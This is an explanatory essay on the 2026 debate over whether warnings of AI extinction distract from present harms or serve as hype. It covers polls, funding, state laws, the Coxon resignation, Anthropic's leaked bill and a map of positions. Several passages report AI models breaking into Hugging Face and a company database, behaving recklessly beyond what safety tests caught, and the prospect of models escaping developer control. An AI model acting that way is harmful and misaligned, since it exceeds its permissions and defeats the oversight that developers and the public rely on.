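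In a 2023 analysis cited by Swoboda and colleagues, Grunewald looked at behaviour outside an experiment. After extinction from AI became a major news story in spring 2023, Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" rose, and prominent critics of present harms gained Twitter followers faster. But interest in all AI topics was growing at the time, and Grunewald tried to allow for this with a statistical model. In this model, more searches about existential risk went with somewhat fewer about copyright, slightly fewer about AI ethics, and no clear change for algorithmic bias. Grunewald considers the model weak evidence, since other events could have affected all these searches.

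Experts also divide their concern between the two kinds of danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 types of AI risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice (26.8 per cent), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent), while 21.6 per cent chose dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Random selection would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so experts chose even the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict.

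### What the polls of 2026 found

Most Americans seem to worry about both catastrophe and present harms. In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup found in 2026 that 79 per cent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63 per cent of voters said AI hurt privacy.

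If 73 per cent of the public are concerned about survival and 79 per cent expect job losses, at least 52 per cent must do both, because the two figures add up to 152 per cent. We can work out this minimum without a poll that reports how many people gave both answers, but it assumes that both polls describe the same public accurately.

The Quinnipiac poll also provides a rough test of distraction over time. It came out in the same month as the extinction warnings that prompted Ball's article. If such warnings drove out everyday worries, the share of people who expected AI to harm their daily lives should have fallen, but it had hardly changed since March. Much else happened in those six months, so this is only mild evidence against the critics.

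Other polls are less useful here because their questions combine the two worries. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents hold that view, but they could hold it because they fear for humanity or because they fear losing a job in a call centre.

### Research money

Grunewald also looked at grants to organisations that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 in 2021 to cover five years and $1.33 million in August 2023 to cover three, a rise from $114,000 a year to about $443,000. Ford's support for DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000 over the same period. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not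 say over how many years.

These figures rule out the simplest version of the claim, that funders abandoned such work as soon as extinction became a popular subject. They don't rule out that the grants would have been larger if nobody had been talking about extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 money may reflect decisions they made before the warnings spread.

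It also matters whether critics mean the amount of money spent on present harms or its share of the total. If funders spend $10 million a year on present harms and nothing on catastrophes, and a donor who had never supported AI research then gives $10 million to prevent extinction, the share for present harms falls from 100 to 50 per cent, but the amount stays the same. A falling share is evidence of distraction only if the new money would otherwise have gone to present harms, and a donor worried about extinction might instead have given it to malaria research or kept it.

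### Lawmakers' time

If warnings of catastrophe had taken over American state legislatures, a large part of their AI bills would be about frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) sorts the year's bills by subject:

| Subject | Share of state AI bills, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Government use of AI | 14.6% |
| Automated and other high-risk decisions | 11.7% |
| Generative AI | 10.9% |
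| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |
| AI safety | 5.4% |
| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% |

Bills on safety and frontier models together made up 8.3 per cent, while those on high-risk decisions, employment and health made up 30.1 per cent.

The laws passed in 2026 follow the same pattern. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen were about companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend, and at least six limited how health insurers may use AI. Illinois was the only state about to add a full law on frontier models. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also finds that states are writing separate bills for separate harms.

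This is stronger evidence against distraction than California's 2024 veto of a catastrophic-risk bill, which Swoboda and colleagues mention, because California passed SB 53 a year later. But the number of laws doesn't show how much time legislators spent on each subject. Babwah Brennen writes that frontier models have been at the forefront of state and federal debates for several years, so they have evidently taken up far more discussion than their share of laws suggests. A critic could fairly ask what else legislators might have done with that time. Congress may also differ from the states.

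Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against one present harm, algorithmic discrimination, in which automated systems treat groups of people unfairly. Colorado passed a broad law against such discrimination in 2024 but has since greatly narrowed it. Federal pressure is a more plausible cause than warnings of extinction. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but said the federal government should leave child-safety laws alone. States then passed many laws to protect children, and Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have influenced their choices.

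According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate risks. It also said nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The paper itself criticizes both sides for paying too little attention to poorer countries. Kenya, for example, had serious misinformation campaigns even before chatbots, and the 109 American laws do nothing for people there.

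### Blame

Gebru and colleagues wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Ball applies this to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. News reports described a model that had "gone rogue", but Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI. The company had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, and staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been watching.

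Mitchell's account shows that OpenAI was at fault, but not that the model's behaviour was harmless. If a tiger escapes because a keeper left the gate open, the zoo is responsible, but the tiger is still dangerous and needs to be enclosed. People can hold a company responsible and still worry about what its models do.

The critics would be right if talk of rogue AI led people to excuse the companies. The American public shows little sign of this. Quinnipiac University found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. It also found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

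Fear of rogue AI has also led to proposals to make companies more accountable. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act, for example, is close to what Gebru and colleagues asked for in 2023. Wording could still matter in court, where a company might argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* finds that describing AI as if it were a person can hide the human decisions behind it, but says researchers have not yet established how much this contributes to distraction.

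### Present harms that add up

People on both sides usually treat the two kinds of danger as separate. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects this division. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly destroys or permanently cripples humanity, with an *accumulative* one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

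Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Fake media have made it almost impossible to agree on facts. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer trust what they are told, so governments can't restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

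A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a cyberattack on this scale has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and society would fail to recover from 1 in 1,000 such attacks. The yearly chance of permanent collapse is then 1 in 100,000. If distrust and unemployment raise the failure rate to 1 in 100, the yearly chance of collapse rises tenfold to 1 in 10,000, even though attacks are no more common. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that existing AI could make other existential risks worse in this way.

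Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But people also recovered from the pandemic, so it is evidence of resilience as well as fragility. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to improve monitoring through a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The 2040 story shows how an accumulative catastrophe might happen, but nobody has yet estimated how likely one is.

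If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the work that critics want, such as protecting elections from deepfakes, is also work against existential risk. But justifying all such work that way would be a mistake. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm could contribute to a collapse, and hiring software that rejects people unfairly harms them even if civilisation is never in danger. A grant to study that software also can't pay for safer test environments.

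## Whether the warnings are hype, and how the positions line up

Many critics who say that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms also call the warnings hype. Hype is a claim that goes beyond the evidence for it. It can be hopeful, such as a company's promise that its chatbot will soon cure cancer, or fearful, such as a critic's claim that the same chatbot will soon abolish work. By this definition, whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence, not on the speaker's sincerity.

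Some scholars define hype more broadly. A post for 4S, an association of researchers who study science and technology, includes collective frenzy and strong emotion in its definition, along with exaggerated claims. This definition helps describe a boom, but people can also get excited about something real. A definition limited to exaggerated claims is easier to apply because anyone can compare a claim with its evidence.

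### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A company exaggerates what its product can do, and a critic believes the company and warns how terrible such a powerful product would be. Readers conclude that the product must be powerful, and the company gets free advertising from an apparent opponent.

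In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw discusses the writer Cory Doctorow's example of Facebook's "mind-control ray". Facebook's parent company, Meta, tells investors that it is amazingly good at making people buy things. Critics who accuse Facebook of controlling minds are angrily repeating that claim. Asking whether the advertisements work at all would worry the company more.

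Vinsel was writing about critics of technology, not AI companies. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes a 2024 follow-up in which he complained that academics denounce the harm technology does and then study fashionable inventions that few people use yet. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied his idea to warnings of extinction.

Critics who focus on AI's present harms can engage in criti-hype too. Someone who warns that AI will replace half of all office workers next year is accepting the companies' forecasts. The complaint that Epic's sepsis program missed two thirds of cases doesn't depend on forecasts, so it would still be true if AI never improved again.

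Calling the warnings criti-hype also doesn't show that they are wrong, because the term applies only if they exaggerate the technology's power. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned the British government that a uranium bomb could destroy the centre of a large city. Their warning was correct, although it also brought money and staff to their field.

### The resignation of September 2026

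On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), he wrote that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that no laboratory had worked out how to monitor and align its most advanced forms.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that no other human activity is as dangerous. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said executives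 sounded calmer in the press than in private.

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure the researchers were under. He did not call it fake, Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. He named a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities as one possible remedy, according to paddo (2026) in the technology blog post *I Agree With Jacob*.

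Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed within hours. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance of this happening in the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Coxon gave a date without a probability, and Hubinger gave a probability for the period up to 2036, but some accounts combined the two statements. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, or a little over 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, like those of the forecasters and researchers described earlier.

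Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC the next day that the figure was "not unreasonable", as Ball notes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Two more Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Pachocki called for "extreme caution". By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, his post reached about 6 million. Paddo thinks Coxon's post spread further because current employees agreed with it in public. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, adds that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong.

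Then the heads of the companies joined in. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued for the first time that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But he also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he accepted Coxon's diagnosis but not the ban. According to a Chinese magazine article, 南风窗's *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* (2026), Sam Altman called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade unacceptable. Altman said he could pause training if necessary, and that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 given the current state of safety.

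Forlini objected that Coxon's posts were vague. Coxon published no emails or documents and pointed to no project that anyone could shut down. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". They had a point, because the posts are evidence of what insiders believe, but not evidence that they are right.

Other critics attacked Coxon himself. Marcus, who disagrees with him about extinction, said people had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic and had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Sceptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. Coxon had evidently planned the publicity, but a sincere whistleblower would want publicity just as much.

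### Whether the warnings are sincere

People who dismiss such warnings as hype may be making any of three charges:

- The people who give the warnings don't believe them.
- They do believe them, but the warnings help companies sell AI.
- Companies use the warnings to win rules that shut out their rivals. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a law or a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

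The charge of insincerity has the least support, and some of the best-known critics reject it. Richard Seymour, who wrote the *Jacobin* article, does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Marcus thinks there is good reason to believe that people at some of the companies mean what they say.

Coxon's departure also counts against the claim that the warnings are hype. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they begin to own their shares. By 南风窗's account he joined in May, so he would have owned his first shares in November, the month the company went public. (Other accounts say he joined in July.) Someone trying to push up the value of his shares would have stayed to collect them.

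The fear is also older than the products. Seymour notes that it was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

One reply is that people who believed they might be helping to kill everyone would stop. Many at Anthropic answer that if they stopped, less careful developers would build powerful AI first. Seymour thinks the risk has become the justification for the work. A researcher can sincerely believe Anthropic's argument and still find it convenient, because it gives him a reason to keep the job that pays his salary. Coxon rejected the argument and left, while Hubinger accepts it and has stayed.

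### Whether fear sells

Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not". He says investors are paying for the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. He adds that hundreds of billions of dollars flowed into AI after the 2023 letter that asked for a pause.

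Marcus goes further and thinks ten years of such talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He considers that concentration of power dangerous in itself. He writes that each new warning leads venture capitalists to invest billions more.

It may seem strange that anyone would pay more for a company whose product might kill them, but an example with invented numbers shows how it could happen. An investor thinks a company will be worth $3 trillion if AI becomes very powerful and people survive, and $300 billion if AI stays ordinary. She gives very powerful AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving and a one-in-six chance of killing everyone if it does, in which case the shares are worth nothing. Her valuation is:

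0.3 × 5/6 × $3 trillion + 0.7 × $300 billion = $960 billion

Then a frightening post convinces her that very powerful AI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving. Her estimate of the chance of extinction doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, but her valuation rises to $1.62 trillion.

Fear of AI helps a seller only if buyers expect nobody to act on it. If the post also persuades her that governments have an even chance of stopping very powerful AI, which would leave the company worth $300 billion, her valuation falls back to $960 billion.

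Anthropic's share sale fits the first half of this story. On 19 November the company sold about $81 billion of stock, and by the end of the day investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Ten weeks earlier its own head of alignment science had put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent, which evidently did not deter investors.

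It is much harder to show that the warning attracted them, because they could also look at the company's sales and try its models. One test is whether companies that give no such warnings do worse. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction, yet the company has put tens of billions of dollars into AI. *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026) finds that the heads of American laboratories keep writing essays about the dangers of AI, while their Chinese counterparts mostly don't and keep releasing products. A company can therefore sell AI without frightening people, though fear may still help a particular firm. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Anthropic has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading companies. That reputation is worth more to customers who think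 AI is dangerous.

The warnings also create risks for the companies. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued five AI developers on 12 November. The groups want a California court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the company leaders' warnings as evidence. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's posts "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development. If the companies' only aim were marketing, issuing such warnings would be reckless. But the lawsuit may fail and the bill may never pass, in which case the warnings will have done the companies little harm.

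### Anthropic's leaked bill

Rules can protect large companies because much of the cost of following them is fixed. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends half. Marc Andreessen had this in mind when he wrote about "Bootleggers" who profit from regulation.

The best evidence about what an AI company wants from the law is a draft that Anthropic was privately showing to members of Congress until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Its main terms appear in Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and in Hashim's analysis:

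- The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, would have to be at stake.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would judge the case "without deference" to the department or to any independent evaluator.
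- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the company they were checking could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.
- The bill would override some state laws on AI safety and prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

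Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim said it had better provisions than the rival FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape containment. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules.

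The draft would have limited the government's power over every developer, including Anthropic's competitors. It required no expensive licences, which a company trying to shut out smaller rivals would ask for, so it doesn't match the regulatory capture that Andreessen described. It looks more like self-protection by a company whose model the government had forced off the market in June. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce rules against everyone. Critics can still call the draft an attempt at capture, because weak rules can serve an industry as well as strict ones.

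Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, defended Anthropic's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the harm thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model is so great that courts should guard against its abuse. He compared it with emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He also promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that a factory accident does limited harm, whereas some mistakes with AI could be irreversible. He wants the government to be able to halt a model first and argue in court afterwards.

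On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's policy ideas as legislative text, and that his team had gone beyond what it was supposed to do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He had not read the result. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese report on the same statement, adds that he took responsibility and called the wording on state laws too broad. He also said that Anthropic had promoted bills stronger than California's in five other states and had helped Illinois pass the strictest law in the country.

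If that is right, Anthropic has not simply been trying to keep the rules weak. But the federal draft would have overridden much of what those states were passing, and members of Congress had the draft, whether or not Amodei had read it.

His statement brought new accusations. One user of X asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and said everything he did was meant to give Anthropic control over who may develop AI. Others thought he wanted to suppress open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's. A rule that developers must be able to shut down their models would prevent them from publishing the weights of the most capable ones, and that would help Anthropic. The rule would also be reasonable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Because the same rule can serve both a company and the public, we cannot infer why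 Anthropic supports it from the fact that Anthropic would benefit.

Critics on the right, such as Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, complain that Amodei keeps asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company. Safety advocates complain that his draft was too weak. If a company is guilty of capture whether it supports strict rules or lax ones, nothing it does could count in its favour. A fairer test is whether the company will accept rules as strict as independent safety advocates want, and Anthropic failed that test on the federal draft.

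### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

People who sell no AI also give these warnings, and they would have little reason to if the warnings were only a sales technique. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. It said AI might then develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to the China analyst Matt Sheehan, no Chinese outlet this authoritative had used stronger language on the subject (Jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

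The same post says that some people may read the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy, and that the article did not call for slowing down. The Party also has a motive to call AI dangerous, since the danger gives it a reason to supervise AI companies. But it gains nothing when investors pay more for Anthropic's shares. A warning from Beijing is therefore good evidence against the idea that such fears exist only to sell American AI.

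The fact that Chinese writers share these fears is weaker evidence that the fears are justified, because they read American research and may be repeating its arguments. Repetition doesn't make an argument stronger. Similarly, Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and his independence makes him more credible, but his reasons overlap with those of people still at the companies.

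Most people on both sides have something at stake. Marcus estimates that those who warn of extinction have raised perhaps a billion dollars for their work. On the other side, Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that regulation could slow down, and Yann LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, has founded a company to build a different kind of AI.

### What a motive can show

When someone has a strong motive to make a claim, the claim should be checked against other evidence. Studies of smokers showed that cigarettes killed people, though tobacco companies had a strong motive to say they were safe. Drug companies have a strong motive to say that their medicines work, and studies of patients have shown that many of them do.

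Probability theory makes this more exact. A statement is evidence for a danger only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to make it if the danger were real. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 2 per cent chance before hearing from any insiders. She thinks insiders would sound the alarm 90 per cent of the time if the danger were serious and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. After they sound it, her estimate should rise to about 6 per cent:

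(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.058

If she then learns that insiders profit from alarm and would sound it 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger is real, their warning is no evidence either way, and her estimate goes back to 2 per cent, not to zero. A motive can cancel the value of someone's word, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from experiments and incidents.

Ball and Marcus's objection that the insiders are experts in the wrong subject is stronger than the objection about motive. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". People who train models know a lot about how models behave in tests, but not necessarily about how diseases spread, how wars go or how a society recovers from disaster. An estimate of the chance of extinction depends on all of these. Hubinger therefore deserves more trust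 when he says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, since alignment is his field, than when he estimates the chance of human extinction.

Seymour also disputes the substance of the warnings. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers say it "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, and then they treat the want as a real force that could produce further wants, such as a desire not to be switched off. He thinks criti-hype exploits this slip. The argument is a fair warning about careless language, but Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database whether or not it had a goal.

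Some of the warnings have better evidence than others. The evidence that AI *could* cause a catastrophe includes the break-ins of 2026 and the laboratories' own admissions about alignment. Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent has less support, because no measurement favours it over 1 per cent or 30. Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous has less still, since nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people today and nobody has shown that any AI system could. By the definition at the start of this section, that claim is hype, however sincerely he meant it. The promise in the headline of Ball's article, that AI will not be what kills us, is also hype, because nobody has evidence for it.

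### Two questions that divide the positions

Much of the disagreement described so far comes down to two questions. The first is whether AI will soon be very powerful, for example able to match human experts at almost any intellectual work within about ten years. The second is whether it is very dangerous on balance, counting its benefits. The table groups some of the people in this debate by their answers and gives the policy each favours.

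| | Very dangerous on balance | Less dangerous, or worth the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Very powerful soon** | Yudkowsky and Soares: a ban on building superintelligence<br>Coxon: perhaps a temporary ban on improving models<br>Hinton: approval before release<br>Bengio: an international regulator<br>Amodei: slower progress, with outside evaluators | Andreessen: no slowing down<br>Belrose and Pope: ordinary testing and retraining<br>Bostrom: fast development, then a brief pause before full use |
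| **Less powerful, or not soon** | Gebru and Bender: disclosure of training data, and companies that answer for their products<br>Ball: laws against fraud, deepfakes and other present harms<br>Marcus: safety review before wide release | Narayanan and Kapoor: resilience instead of restriction<br>LeCun: open research, with limits that engineers build in |

Some of these placements are rough. Bostrom thinks superintelligence might well kill everyone, and he is on the right only because he expects it to save so many lives if it doesn't. Amodei also expects enormous benefits and runs a company that is building the technology, so he sits near the line. LeCun expects machines to match people eventually, but not through today's language models. Altman is the hardest to place because he signed the statement on extinction, then opposed requiring approval before release, and now says he would pause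 training if he had to.

The table also leaves out how much people trust the AI companies, which matters for the charge of hype because warnings from people who distrust the companies are poor advertising for their products. The day after Coxon resigned, Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 statement, published an attack on the companies. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) argues that some people there imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, takes catastrophic harm seriously and asks why ruthless private companies should have such power.

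The cell a person is in doesn't determine which laws they want. Marcus rejects the prediction of extinction and is in a different cell from Hinton, but he told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's, which is close to what Hinton wants. Amodei and Yudkowsky are in the same cell but want very different laws.

### Opposite reasons for rejecting the warnings

Present-harms critics and technical optimists reject the warnings for conflicting reasons, though a politician might cite them together as proof that experts are unconvinced. Gebru and Bender think that "powerful digital minds" are imaginary and that the companies' ordinary conduct is harmful. Andreessen thinks such minds are coming and will do enormous good. The cures for disease he predicts require AI to become that powerful, and if it does, Gebru and Bender lose their main reason for dismissing a catastrophe.

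Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic gives very powerful AI a 2 per cent chance of arriving soon, and a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her overall estimate of the risk is 1 per cent. An optimist gives it a 90 per cent chance of arriving soon and a 1 per cent chance of then causing a catastrophe, which comes to 0.9 per cent, so the two seem to agree. If AI then improves so quickly that the critic also accepts a 90 per cent chance of arrival, her overall estimate rises to 45 per cent, while the optimist's stays at 0.9 per cent.

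She could avoid this conclusion by adopting the optimist's view that engineers can keep powerful AI under control. But that would be a new argument, and many present-harms critics would find it hard to accept because it means trusting the companies.

### Which positions the progress of 2026 has strained

The proofs and the faster AI research of 2026 most challenge the position in the bottom row of the table. Gebru and Bender's 2021 paper compared language models to parrots that string words together without understanding them. That comparison is hard to reconcile with a model that proves theorems mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But their complaints about fraud, prejudice and concentrated power never depended on AI being weak, and most become more serious as it gets stronger. The new results challenge the critics who dismissed future dangers *because* the technology did not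 work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case has weakened less, because their main claim is about how slowly organisations change, though the faster AI research counts against them. LeCun can still cite robots and laboratory work, where progress has been slower.

Some people have already changed rows, as Dwarkesh Patel did in November when he shortened his forecast for superintelligence. Moving up the table doesn't show whether someone belongs in the left or right column, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what AI can do but not whether it will do what people want.

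The technical optimists were right about AI's power, but their case is weaker on control. Anthropic's tests missed how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave, although its newer models have done better.

Those who fear a catastrophe also have a stronger case that AI is powerful. Their case that it is dangerous has grown much less, since the models in the 2026 incidents were reckless but did not try to seize power. Coxon's date will not test the fear very well, because if everyone is alive in 2031, he can still say that AI *could* have killed them.

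Within that group, Amodei's position is the hardest to defend. Anthropic's founders reasoned that if someone was going to build dangerous AI, it should be a careful company with the best safety research. That reasoning holds only if the research keeps up with the models, and Hubinger, who leads that research, says there is no plan yet for a superintelligence. Amodei conceded part of this in his September essay. For years he had argued that a company could keep advancing its models while spending more on safety. He now thinks that spending more is not enough unless the models also improve more slowly.
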